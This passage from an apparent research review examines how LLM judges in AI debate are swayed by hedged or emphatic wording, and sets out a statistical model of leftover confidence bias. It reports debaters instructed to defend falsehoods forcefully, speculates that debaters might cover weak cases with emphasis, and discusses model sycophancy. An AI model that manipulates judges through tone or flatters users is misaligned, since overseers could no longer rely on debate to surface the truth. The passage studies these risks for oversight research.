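| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedges made every judge stricter with both right and wrong answers. Larger models were usually less affected, but GPT-4o's accuracy on the right answers fell 19 points. On Bing's right answers it fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%. Over all 2,000 answers, right and wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy works out to 89.6% for the plain versions, 89.2% with boosters and 79.7% with hedges.

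Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that accepted marked answers more readily. This looks like an error in their combined results, where the figures for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped. The table above uses their separate results for the two sets of questions, in which GPT-4-turbo also penalizes hedges.

They also report a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that differ between the plain and marked versions, in either direction. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged GPT-4's right answers with hedges added, 7.0% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. The switch rate is the sum, 8.8%, while accuracy fell by the difference, 5.2 points. A high switch rate shows that wording affects a judge's verdicts, but the change in accuracy is needed to see the direction of the net effect.

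Nine human annotators, recruited through a university's online community, did the same task on 100 of the answers. They worked in three groups of three, and each group saw only one version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain answers and those with boosters, and 87.0% on those with hedges. Each version received 300 verdicts, so the 0.3-point gap is a difference of one verdict.

That sample is too small to rule out a modest bias. A rough 95% interval for the gap extends about five points either way, and the true interval is wider because the people in each group marked the same hundred answers. GPT-4o's ten-point fall over the full set is larger than that, so people with an answer key probably react less to hedges than GPT-4o did. Lee and colleagues did not test people without a key, and a human judge in a debate would not have one.

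### Two answers and no key

EMBER's second part is closer to a debate, because the judge chooses between two answers without a reference. For 823 instructions, such as "Convert 5 seconds to milliseconds", GPT-4o wrote a right answer and a subtly wrong one. Lee and colleagues prepared each answer in plain, hedged and boosted forms, tried all nine combinations and showed every pair in both orders.

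The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked the right answer. The wrong answer is plain throughout. The last two columns give the change from the first column in log-odds, the scale of the verdict regression.

| Judge | Both plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer boosted | Log-odds change, hedge | Log-odds change, booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | −1.3 | −0.5 |
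| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | −0.6 | −0.3 |

GPT-4o dropped only five points when the hedge was added, but most of these pairs were easy for it. If the two sides were evenly matched, a change of −0.6 in log-odds would cut the hedged side's chance of winning from 50% to 35%.

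Lee and colleagues ran a closer contest, in which Llama-3-70B judged answers from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model. Both, one or neither of the answers might be right. The judge preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when those answers alone contained hedges. The drop was 36 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the same judge in the table. On the log-odds scale the two effects are much more similar, at −1.6 and −1.1, so most of the difference between the drops came from the contest being closer.

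Boosters also reduced an answer's votes. All five judges liked plain answers best, boosted ones next and hedged ones least. A single linear term for confidence would not capture this order, so the regression needs separate terms for hedges and boosters, or confidence scores grouped into bands.

EMBER's boosters are unlike those in most debates, though. "I am confident", "I am certain" and "I know" make up 43% of them, and others are labels such as "Certainty level: high". "Undoubtedly" and "definitely" together make up under 6%. The judges may have disliked answers in which the writer describes their own certainty, and that would be little evidence of how they treat an argument with "undoubtedly" in the middle of a sentence.

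Hedges also changed verdicts when both answers had them. Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts in this case, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The two answers in such a pair would show almost no difference in confidence, so a verdict regression would not adjust these verdicts.

Lee and colleagues separately tested two changes to Llama-3-70B's prompt, a warning that markers may be deceiving and a request for reasoning before the verdict. Both helped less than the raw accuracies suggest. With reasoning, the judge picked the right answer in 94.8% of plain pairs, up from 88.5%, and hedging the right answer lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points instead of 16.5. But on the log-odds scale, the effect of hedging was −1.0, compared with −1.1 before, so the judge had become better at the task but was about as sensitive to hedges. With the warning, the effect was also −1.0.

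The same changes did harm on single answers with a key. Hedging GPT-4's right answers lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 3.0 points with the ordinary prompt, 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. By these figures, both methods made the judge less robust, although Lee and colleagues conclude that they make judges more robust without solving the problem.

### A penalty that disappeared

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to extend EMBER's finding to other languages but came to doubt part of it. They used short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and each answer was written in an assertive style, which states it directly, and a hedged style, which puts a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" in front of it. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, always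 saw a reference answer.

In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95%) in the assertive style and 12 of 20 (60%) in the hedged style. Datta and Baitalik read the errors and found Hindi phrasings that were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They rewrote the templates and expanded the set to 320 questions, or 5,120 items. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the assertive right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

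Only ten errors remained, and none came from hedging. Seven occurred because the benchmark marked "Luna" wrong when the reference answer was "Moon". The Hindi repair and the increase in the number of questions were made at the same time, so the data cannot show how much of the pilot's gap came from the bad Hindi and how much from having only five questions.

Datta and Baitalik then showed the judge two answers at once and asked which was more correct, allowing ties. Each row of the table covers 1,280 comparisons.

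| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

A wrong assertive answer beat a correct hedged one only twice, but an assertive answer almost always beat an equally correct hedged one. The paper interprets this as evidence that the judge looks at correctness first and uses assertiveness to break ties.

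The middle row does not quite fit that reading. A judge that simply favored assertive wording would also favor it when both answers were wrong, yet this judge called 89% of those pairs a tie. It may have been comparing each answer with the reference, so that "probably the Moon" matched "the Moon" slightly less well than the unhedged answer did, while two wrong answers matched equally badly. Datta and Baitalik acknowledge that short factual questions favor answers in the form of the reference, and they limit their claim to this kind of task. They tested one judge model and used no human judges.

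An effect that only breaks ties can still decide many debates, because a judge that cannot tell which side is right is in much the same position as one comparing two equally correct answers, except that one debater is wrong.

### Judges from 2026

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. A Llama model rewrote the wrong answers to sound certain and the right ones to sound unsure. The judge had to pick one answer, with no reference answer and no ties allowed. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with three remedies: a warning about confidence bias, a second pass in which the judge critiques its own verdict for bias, and a critique from a separate model trained to detect four other biases.

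| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Separate critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |

These accuracies are high for pairs in which the wording always favors the wrong answer. But Yin and colleagues did not run the judges on the unaltered answers, so we can't tell how many errors the wording caused. Claude Opus 4.6 made five errors in 500 questions. If the rewriting had lowered its log-odds of choosing correctly by 1.0, it would have made about two errors on the unaltered pairs, a difference too small to detect with that many questions. TruthfulQA has also been public for years, and a judge that has learned its answers can score 99% even with a strong bias toward confident wording.

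The warning, an instruction not to penalize answers for expressing doubt, roughly halved the errors of the two weaker judges, from 38 to 20 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to 18 for Gemma 4. But the hedged answer was always the right one in this test, so a judge that merely began to favor hedged answers would improve just as much. Yin and colleagues would need to test pairs with a hedged wrong answer and an emphatic right one to find out whether the warning corrected the bias or reversed it.

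The rewriting may also have been incomplete. Their sample "hedged" answer, that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, contains no hedge. They checked 50 rewritten examples by hand and judged that these read naturally and kept the original facts, but that does not establish that each right answer sounded unsure.

Invented sources lowered accuracy far more than emphatic wording did. In a parallel test, the Llama model added fabricated citations to the wrong answers, and accuracy under the ordinary prompt fell to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4. Phrases such as "According to a 2024 Stanford study" are evidential markers, so a count of boosters and hedges would miss them. They also add false evidence, so this tests content as well as tone.

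*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests the effect of emphatic wording by making one candidate's wording more assertive and leaving the other's unchanged. Under a baseline prompt, the probability of a verdict for the assertive candidate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge, and 35% to 65% of the changes in outcome favored that candidate. Under a prompt labeled SCoT, the probability rose by 8 to 14 points, and 90% to 96% of the changes favored the assertive candidate. Under a prompt labeled PBP, the rise was at most 2 points. The effect of the same wording can therefore vary with the prompt, so an analyst who changes the judge's prompt has to estimate the confidence weight again.

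### Interview answers with no right answer

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested seven fairly small models as interviewers for software jobs. They prepared a confident and a hedged answer with the same content for each of 100 interview questions. Each model scored twenty simulated interviews per style, with ten questions in each, on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. Kharchenko and colleagues report a gap of 25.6%, which appears to be relative to the hedged average. Relative to the confident average, the gap is 20%.

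The models' explanations described the difference in tone as a difference in substance. Llama 70B praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of the confident interviews and 2 of the hedged ones. A debate judge that did the same would cite substance for a verdict based on tone, so reading its explanations would not reveal the bias.

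The experiment is a weak measure of confidence bias. There is no right answer to check the scores against, and an employer may reasonably care how a candidate speaks. The hedges also include approximators, such as "sort of" and "relatively", so the content changed somewhat too.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What the judge saw | Wording compared | Result |
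| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, single answers | One answer and a key | Plain and hedged | GPT-4o accepts 92.7% and 73.7% of GPT-4's right answers |
| Lee and colleagues, pairs | One right and one wrong answer, no key | Right answer plain or hedged | GPT-4o picks the right answer 93.3% and 88.3% of the time |
| Datta and Baitalik, single answers | One answer and a key | Plain and hedged | GPT-4o-mini accepts 99.84% and 99.92% of right answers |
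| Datta and Baitalik, pairs | Two right answers and a key, ties allowed | Plain against hedged | GPT-4o-mini prefers the plain answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs |
| Yin and colleagues | One right and one wrong answer, no key | Emphatic wrong answer against hedged right one | Claude Opus 4.6 is right 99.0% of the time, with no unaltered baseline |
| Kharchenko and colleagues | One interview answer, no right answer | Confident and hedged | Average scores of 3.276 and 2.610 |

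Some of the disagreement comes from differences in terminology. Datta and Baitalik's "assertive" answers contain no boosters, so they correspond to the plain answers in EMBER. Kharchenko and colleagues' "confident" answers are likewise the versions without hedging. In these studies, judges comparing or scoring answers preferred plain answers to hedged ones, as did the reviewers in *Style over Substance?*. There is less evidence that judges favor answers with added boosters, and it is mixed. Boosters helped in *Faithful or Fabricated?* and hurt in EMBER, while Yin and colleagues changed both sides at once, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of boosters.

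The effect of tone also depends on how close the answers are in quality. Even a sizable preference for plain wording rarely changes the verdict when the judge can see that one answer is wrong, but a slight preference can change almost every verdict when the answers are equally good. Tone could therefore affect verdicts in a hard debate more than accuracy on easy questions suggests, so the 99.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 is only mildly reassuring.

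A ceiling effect does not fully explain the conflicting results on single answers. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of accepting GPT-4's correct answers by 1.5. If GPT-4o-mini had reacted as strongly in Datta and Baitalik's test, it would have rejected about nine of the 1,280 hedged correct answers, but it rejected one.

The strength of the hedges may account for part of the remaining gap. Datta and Baitalik used mild hedges. EMBER's list of twenty doesn't include "I think" or "probably", and its most common entries are "I'm not sure", "I cannot say for certain" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". About 7% of EMBER's hedges are "Seems unlikely", which can reverse a claim, and 4% are "I don't know", which can withdraw it. A judge that rejects "I don't know, but it was Neil Young" is arguably following its instructions. The human annotators did not mark such answers down, but only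 about eleven of the 100 questions in the sample would have had answers containing either phrase.

When a judge has no answer key, some discount for hedging may be sensible. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of language models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their other answers. Suppose a judge sees one hedged and one unhedged answer and knows only that exactly one is right. If those error rates apply and the answers are independent, the unhedged answer is right 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1.0. That is close to the discount that Llama-3-70B applied in EMBER's pairs and larger than GPT-4o's 0.6. These two judges might therefore show little or no confidence bias on ordinary answers.

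This defense is weaker in a debate. Models probably hedge more on hard questions, but two debaters always face the same question, so their hedging is less useful for judging which one is right. Assigning the debaters their sides makes it less useful still. Hedging is a poor signal even in ordinary answers, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. It scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The defense fails altogether when the judge has an answer key, because the judge can then check the answer without relying on hedges. GPT-4o's 19-point loss in EMBER is therefore the clearest evidence of bias in these experiments, apart from the hedges that changed the claim.

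This evidence is also about an old judge. Across EMBER's pairs, the penalty for a hedge fell from 1.3 for Llama-3-8B to 0.6 for GPT-4o, so stronger models might react even less. None of these experiments measured that penalty for a 2026 judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no room to show an effect, and the 7% to 8% error rates of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 give only an upper limit on the share of verdicts that the wording made wrong.

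An analyst can run the same kind of experiment on the judge and debates being studied. In the aircraft debate, where the judge picked the test flight in eight of ten readings, the analyst could delete the emphatic argument's four boosters. If the judge then picks the test flight in six of ten readings, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41, so the boosters added about 1.0 to the log-odds in this debate. Ten readings give only a rough estimate, but averaging over a few hundred debates would give a steadier one. The analyst could compare that average with the weight that the verdict regression assigns to the same change in score. The method needs no confidence score, so errors in the score cannot affect it. However, it needs a second set of verdicts and works only for markers that an editor can remove without changing what the debater claims.

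## Confidence in debates and in preference data

In an unedited debate, the argument that sounds more confident may also be longer, better supported or closer to what the judge already believed. An analyst therefore can't infer from the effects measured on edited answers how many ordinary verdicts depend on tone. Tone could also matter less in a debate, because an opponent can attack an overstated claim.

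### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tests whether a judge will choose a confident wrong answer over a neutral correct one. For each question from TruthfulQA, which Yin and colleagues also used, one agent explained the right answer briefly and neutrally. A second agent defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally, under instructions never to express doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A judge read the two texts in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles, and the researchers tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at ten length limits from 30 to 300 words.

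The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer. Agarwal and Khanna's main measure weights each verdict by the judge's confidence, *c*.

weighted override rate = sum of *c* over the wrong verdicts ÷ sum of *c* over all verdicts

They compute *c* by dividing the judge's rating by 5 and multiplying the result by the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, and *c* is 0.5 when it is wrong and 0.7 when it is right. The plain override rate is 30%, and the weighted rate is 1.5 ÷ 6.4, or 23%. The confidence in this formula is the judge's, so the weighted rate measures how serious the errors are, not how much the liar's tone caused them.

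Agarwal and Khanna chart the weighted rates by subject, question type and length. For most models the rate was lowest at a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral 7B's rate rose again, while that of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, stayed fairly low. They suggest that very short answers give the judge too little information and long ones expose it to more rhetoric.

The design can't show how much of any override rate is due to confidence. The right answer was always neutral and the wrong one always forceful, and the researchers didn't run a version in which both agents wrote in the same style. A judge that knew nothing about a subject and ignored tone would still pick the wrong answer half the time. The forceful texts also appealed to emotion, left out contrary evidence and added false support. In one example, the persuasive agent is asked whether sharks can get cancer and answers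 "Absolutely not", claiming that sharks have a unique immune system. A judge that believed that claim was misled by content as well as tone.

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are also common misconceptions, and a small model may have learned some of them in training. In those cases the judge favored the false answer before reading the argument.

### Debaters who all expect to win

A judge would be right to trust confident debaters if they sounded sure only when they had the better case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether models' confidence follows the strength of their position. Ten models held three-round debates on six policy motions. After each speech, the model that gave it bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The bets were private in all but one setting, and each setting had 60 debates.

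| Setting | Average bet after the first speech | Average bet after the last speech | Debates in which both final bets were above 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Same model on both sides | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Same model, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Same model, bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

If two opponents are well calibrated, their bets on winning should add up to about 100. When different models debated each other, their final bets added up to 167 on average. Both sides also grew more confident as they heard the other's arguments, although at most one of them could have become more likely to win.

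A debater's certainty can be useful to a judge even if the debater is overconfident. If winners usually bet 90 and losers 80, the gap would identify the winner even though both bets were too high. Prasad and Nguyen could not check this, because policy motions have no answer key and their six AI judges disagreed with one another and gave different verdicts on identical debates. The bets also depend heavily on things other than the strength of the case. First bets in debates between different models ranged from 65.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.1 for a small DeepSeek model, so part of any gap reflects which models are debating. When the researchers told models to consider why the opponent might win, bets rose by only 3 points over a debate, compared with 10 or 11 in most other settings.

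The last row of the table bears on Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters state their confidence openly. Showing the bets to both sides hardly changed them. But these were bets on winning, and a debater may answer differently about the truth of a single claim. The researchers also did not score how sure the speeches sounded, and a model can bet 83 and still write "probably". The study gives reason to doubt that certainty in a debate reveals much, but it leaves open whether judges reward it.

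### Debate experiments without a measure of tone

Two of the 2026 debate studies are much closer to the intended use of debate because their questions have known answers. Neither includes the debaters' tone or expressed confidence in its main analysis.

Carro and colleagues, who found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped language models, recorded the judges' own confidence. For human judges, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Across two groups who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which an adviser argues for an assigned answer without an opponent and the judge can ask questions. Human judges became more confident after consultancy but no more accurate, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The data do not separate the effect of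 the adviser's tone from the effect of its arguments.

Because both debaters were copies of one model, they may have sounded about equally sure. If so, even a judge strongly biased toward confident speakers would show little of that bias in its verdicts. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could check this by scoring the speeches for confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had a proposer solve each coding or logic problem and a critic say whether it agreed. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings, raising its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) by 7 to 16 points compared with having a proposer defend its solution alone.

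They also had transcripts coded for whether the judge checked claims with its own derivation, which is the closest either study comes to evidence about tone. In full debates, the three judges that benefited checked claims this way in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. gpt-oss-20B did so 82% of the time when only the proposer spoke and 31% when a critic also spoke. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 53%. Confidence would probably influence these two judges more than the others, but testing that would require a confidence score for each speech.

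Two more of their results look relevant to tone but are hard to interpret. For the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. This might mean that extra rhetoric has little effect on a judge that checks claims, or that the two sides' rhetoric cancelled out. When only the proposer spoke, its defense made judges more likely to accept its solution, correct or not. This is persuasion, but a plausible wrong explanation could cause it without a confident tone.

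### Assertiveness in human preferences

Preference data are large collections of answer pairs in which people have marked the answer they prefer. Developers train models on these data, so both debaters and judges could learn any preference for certainty that the data contain.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer requests under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

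Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes the other, since a good answer may sound assertive because it is good. The instructions also changed more than tone, as the cautious answers tended to be shorter and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% normally. The researchers therefore left refusals out of the error comparison. The paper also regresses quality scores on ten types of error, but the regression doesn't include assertiveness, so the correlation isn't adjusted for any other variable.

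Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, included assertiveness in a regression on 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive. The regression predicts which answer people preferred, much as a verdict regression predicts a judge's choice, but it codes each feature only as +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of it.

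The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They found that agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but they drew no conclusion about assertiveness.

Their results do limit how large its effect can be, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, a log-odds weight of about 0.24. The hedges in EMBER lowered the right answer's log-odds by 0.6 with GPT-4o as judge and by more with the other judges. The comparison is rough, because hh-rlhf records people's choices between whole answers, while EMBER's rewrites inserted conspicuous hedges.

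The regression may also understate the effect of assertiveness. Its prior, an assumption built in before fitting, pulls every weight toward zero. For a feature on which half the pairs differ, the pull is about 0.05, enough to hide a very small effect. GPT-4 may also have labeled assertive answers as more truthful, in which case the regression would attribute some of the effect of assertiveness to truthfulness.

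Newer work on preference data has mostly studied features other than assertiveness, such as length, formatting and sentiment in the regressions on Chatbot Arena votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the sycophancy result in three datasets, including hh-rlhf. People's preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreeing with the user was appropriate. If assertiveness behaves similarly, a single average weight would hide cases in which people were right to prefer the more assertive answer. The paper didn't test assertiveness.

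### A judge that already agrees

A judge may favor an argument because it already believed the conclusion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive short texts were, from 1 to 7. In their main example, the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers any evidence. Across harmful and false claims, the gap between a claim and its negation averaged up to 3.4 points, depending on the model. None of the four prompts they tried removed this gap, including one that told the model to judge rhetoric whether or not it agreed.

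The same pattern appeared when models judged debates in which both speeches had the same structure. On harmful stereotypes, Gemma-2-9b rated the true side 2.2 points higher, GPT-4o-mini 2.1 points higher, and OLMo-3-7B only 0.4 points higher. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning before rating the sides raised its gap to 2.9 points.

In a debate, the judge is supposed to prefer the true side, so part of this "prejudice" is knowledge. To separate belief from knowledge, Zahraei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on about a thousand documents praising Soriel Anvik, an invented person, so there were no facts about him to know. Its ratings of favorable claims about him then rose by about 1.2 points on average, and its ratings of arguments against him fell by about 1.1. In one of the most striking cases, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6.

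A judge's prior belief can outweigh the debate. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief about each subject in the system prompt, 93.4% of its verdicts after the debate were correct. With a false belief, 8.1% were correct, although the debaters and questions were the same. The difference is 5.1 in log-odds, several times the largest effect of a hedge in EMBER. Some of this difference comes from the model following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave it strong reasons to change. A cue from outside the debate can have a similar effect. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to the same system both confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows. The one that had also seen a false warning, supposedly from an expert, still judged the migration a failure.

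Prior agreement distorts an estimate of confidence bias only if it correlates with expressed confidence, and there is reason to think it does. A debater probably writes more firmly when it believes its assigned answer, and the judge is then likely to believe that answer too, because debaters and judges are trained on much the same text. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Corvalán and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same team, reports that debaters persuaded judges better when they argued for their own beliefs. A verdict regression that omits the judge's prior belief would attribute some of those wins to tone.

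The bias can also run the other way if honest debaters hedge more and the judge can already answer many of the questions. The judge then votes for hedged arguments because it recognizes that they are right, and the regression underestimates the weight the judge gives to confidence on questions it cannot answer on its own, which are the questions debate is meant for.

### What a direct test would record

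The studies above each recorded part of what a direct test needs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) recruited people by their prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change and measured how debate changed them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), on legal disputes, checked whether a model systematically favored particular parties before attributing its decisions to the arguments. A test of confidence bias in debate would combine such checks with a confidence score. For every debate it would record:

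- the judge's probability for each answer before it reads any argument, with the answers shown in both orders
- a confidence score for each speech, separate hedge and booster rates, length and formatting, with human ratings for a sample
- which answer is right, which debater defended it, and what each debater believed before it received its side
- the judge's probability after the debate, and whether it checked the claims itself
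- the judge's probability after reading a copy of the debate without its markers

The first and last items matter most, because together they separate the effects of prior belief, argument and wording. Suppose the judge in the aircraft debate had also picked the test flight seven times out of ten with no arguments. The table shows this result next to the earlier results with and without the boosters.

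| What the judge reads | Picks the test flight | Log-odds | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answers only | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | |
| Debate without the boosters | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | −0.44 |
| Debate as written | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | +0.98 |

The arguments moved this judge toward the truth, but the boosters moved it away by a larger amount. The final 80% alone might suggest that the boosters caused the whole preference, although the judge favored the test flight from the start. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a shift of 0.54, which underestimates the boosters' effect by almost half.

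The test would also need many questions for the truth regression, because each question has only one right answer no matter how many verdicts the judge gives. When the sides are evenly matched and confidence is measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the confidence weight in that regression is roughly 2 ÷ √n for n independent questions. The 100 questions that Carro and colleagues wrote would give a standard error of 0.2, so if the weight were 0.4, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.8. Narrowing it to between 0.3 and 0.5 would take about 1,600 questions.

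## How errors in the confidence score leave part of the bias

More debates make the estimated confidence weight more precise, but they don't correct errors in the confidence score. If the score is a noisy measure of how sure each argument sounds, controlling for it removes only part of the effect of tone. The rest ends up in the weights on other variables, where it can be mistaken for the effects of those variables.

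Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise on hot days, so they are correlated (0.49) although neither causes the other. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation (−0.02). Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, only lowers it to 0.33. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times with these ratings, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of the runs.

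Confidence plays the same role in a debate as temperature does here. It affects the verdict and may also be related to which side is wrong, for example if debaters with weak cases write more emphatically. An analyst who controls for a noisy confidence score may then find that the judge favors the wrong side even when both arguments have the same score. The judge is only reacting to confidence that the score missed, but the analyst could easily conclude that it is bad at evaluating evidence.

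### Deriving the leftover bias

Call the two debaters A and B. Let c be the true confidence gap, meaning how much surer A sounds than B, in standard deviations. Let w = c + u be the gap between their confidence scores, where u is the measurement error. Let q be +1 if A defends the wrong answer and −1 if B does.

To isolate the effect of tone, suppose that the two arguments have equal merit and the judge's only reason to prefer one is how sure it sounds. If b is the judge's weight on confidence, then

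log-odds(A wins) = b × c

The wrong side may tend to sound surer. If it does so by g standard deviations on average, then

c = g × q + e

where e is the rest of the gap, which varies from debate to debate.

The analyst knows w and q but not c. If the error is random, and so unrelated to c, q and the verdict, the best estimate of c lies between the average gap for that value of q and the measured gap.

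estimate of c = g × q + r × (w − g × q)

r = Var(c given q) ÷ (Var(c given q) + Var(u))

Var(c given q), the variance of the true gap among debates with the same q, equals the variance of e. Multiplying the estimate by b and collecting terms gives the verdict regression.

log-odds(A wins) = b × r × w + b × g × (1 − r) × q

With a perfect score, r is 1, so confidence has its full weight b and q has a weight of zero. With a noisy score, the weight on confidence shrinks to b × r, which statisticians call attenuation. The weight on q becomes b × g × (1 − r), even though the judge's verdict did not depend directly on which side was wrong.

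If wrong debaters usually sound surer, then a wrong debater whose confidence score equals its opponent's probably sounds a little surer than that score indicates. The judge reacts to how the argument sounds, so it still leans toward the wrong side.

### A worked example

Suppose the true gap has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.43. The reliability of the score is then 1 ÷ 1.43, or 0.70, a little below the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally accept. The judge's weight on confidence is 1.6, as in the earlier aircraft example, and the wrong side sounds half a standard deviation surer on average, so g is 0.5. Sounding surer is therefore evidence of being wrong, whereas in the aircraft example it was weak evidence of being right. This could happen if training had taught debaters to cover weak cases with emphasis.

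Var(c given q) = 1 − 0.5² = 0.75

r = 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.43) = 0.64

The weight on q is therefore 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.29. Without control for confidence, it would be 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.80, so 36% of the bias remains.

| Control for confidence | Weight on the confidence gap | Weight on q | Chance that the wrong side wins at equal merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.80 | 69% |
| Score with a reliability of 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 57% |
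| Perfect score | 1.60 | 0 | 50% |

The leftover bias can hide real skill. Suppose the judge's reading of the substance favors the right side by 0.29 in log-odds, enough for the judge to pick it 57% of the time when both arguments sound equally sure. The leftover bias cancels this, so the estimated weight on q is zero, as if the judge could not tell which side was right. If the right side tends to sound surer, g is negative and the error makes the judge look more discerning than it is. If g is zero, none of the leftover bias ends up in the weight on q.

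The smaller weight on confidence still affects individual verdicts. In the aircraft debate, subtracting 1.6 from the test flight's log-odds of 1.39 changed the verdict to the commercial flight. With the noisy score, if the measured gap is exactly right, the correction is only 1.02, which leaves the test flight with a 59% chance.

The measured gap will often be wrong, though. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.66, so a typical correction could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.68. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correction overturns this verdict only about 29% of the time.

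Attenuation also shrinks the estimate of confidence bias that comes from comparing two regressions. With a reliability of 0.70 and no other covariates, the weights of 1.6 and 0.4 in the earlier example would come out at about 1.12 and 0.28, and the analyst would estimate the bias at 0.84 instead of 1.2.

### Why 36% remains and not 30%

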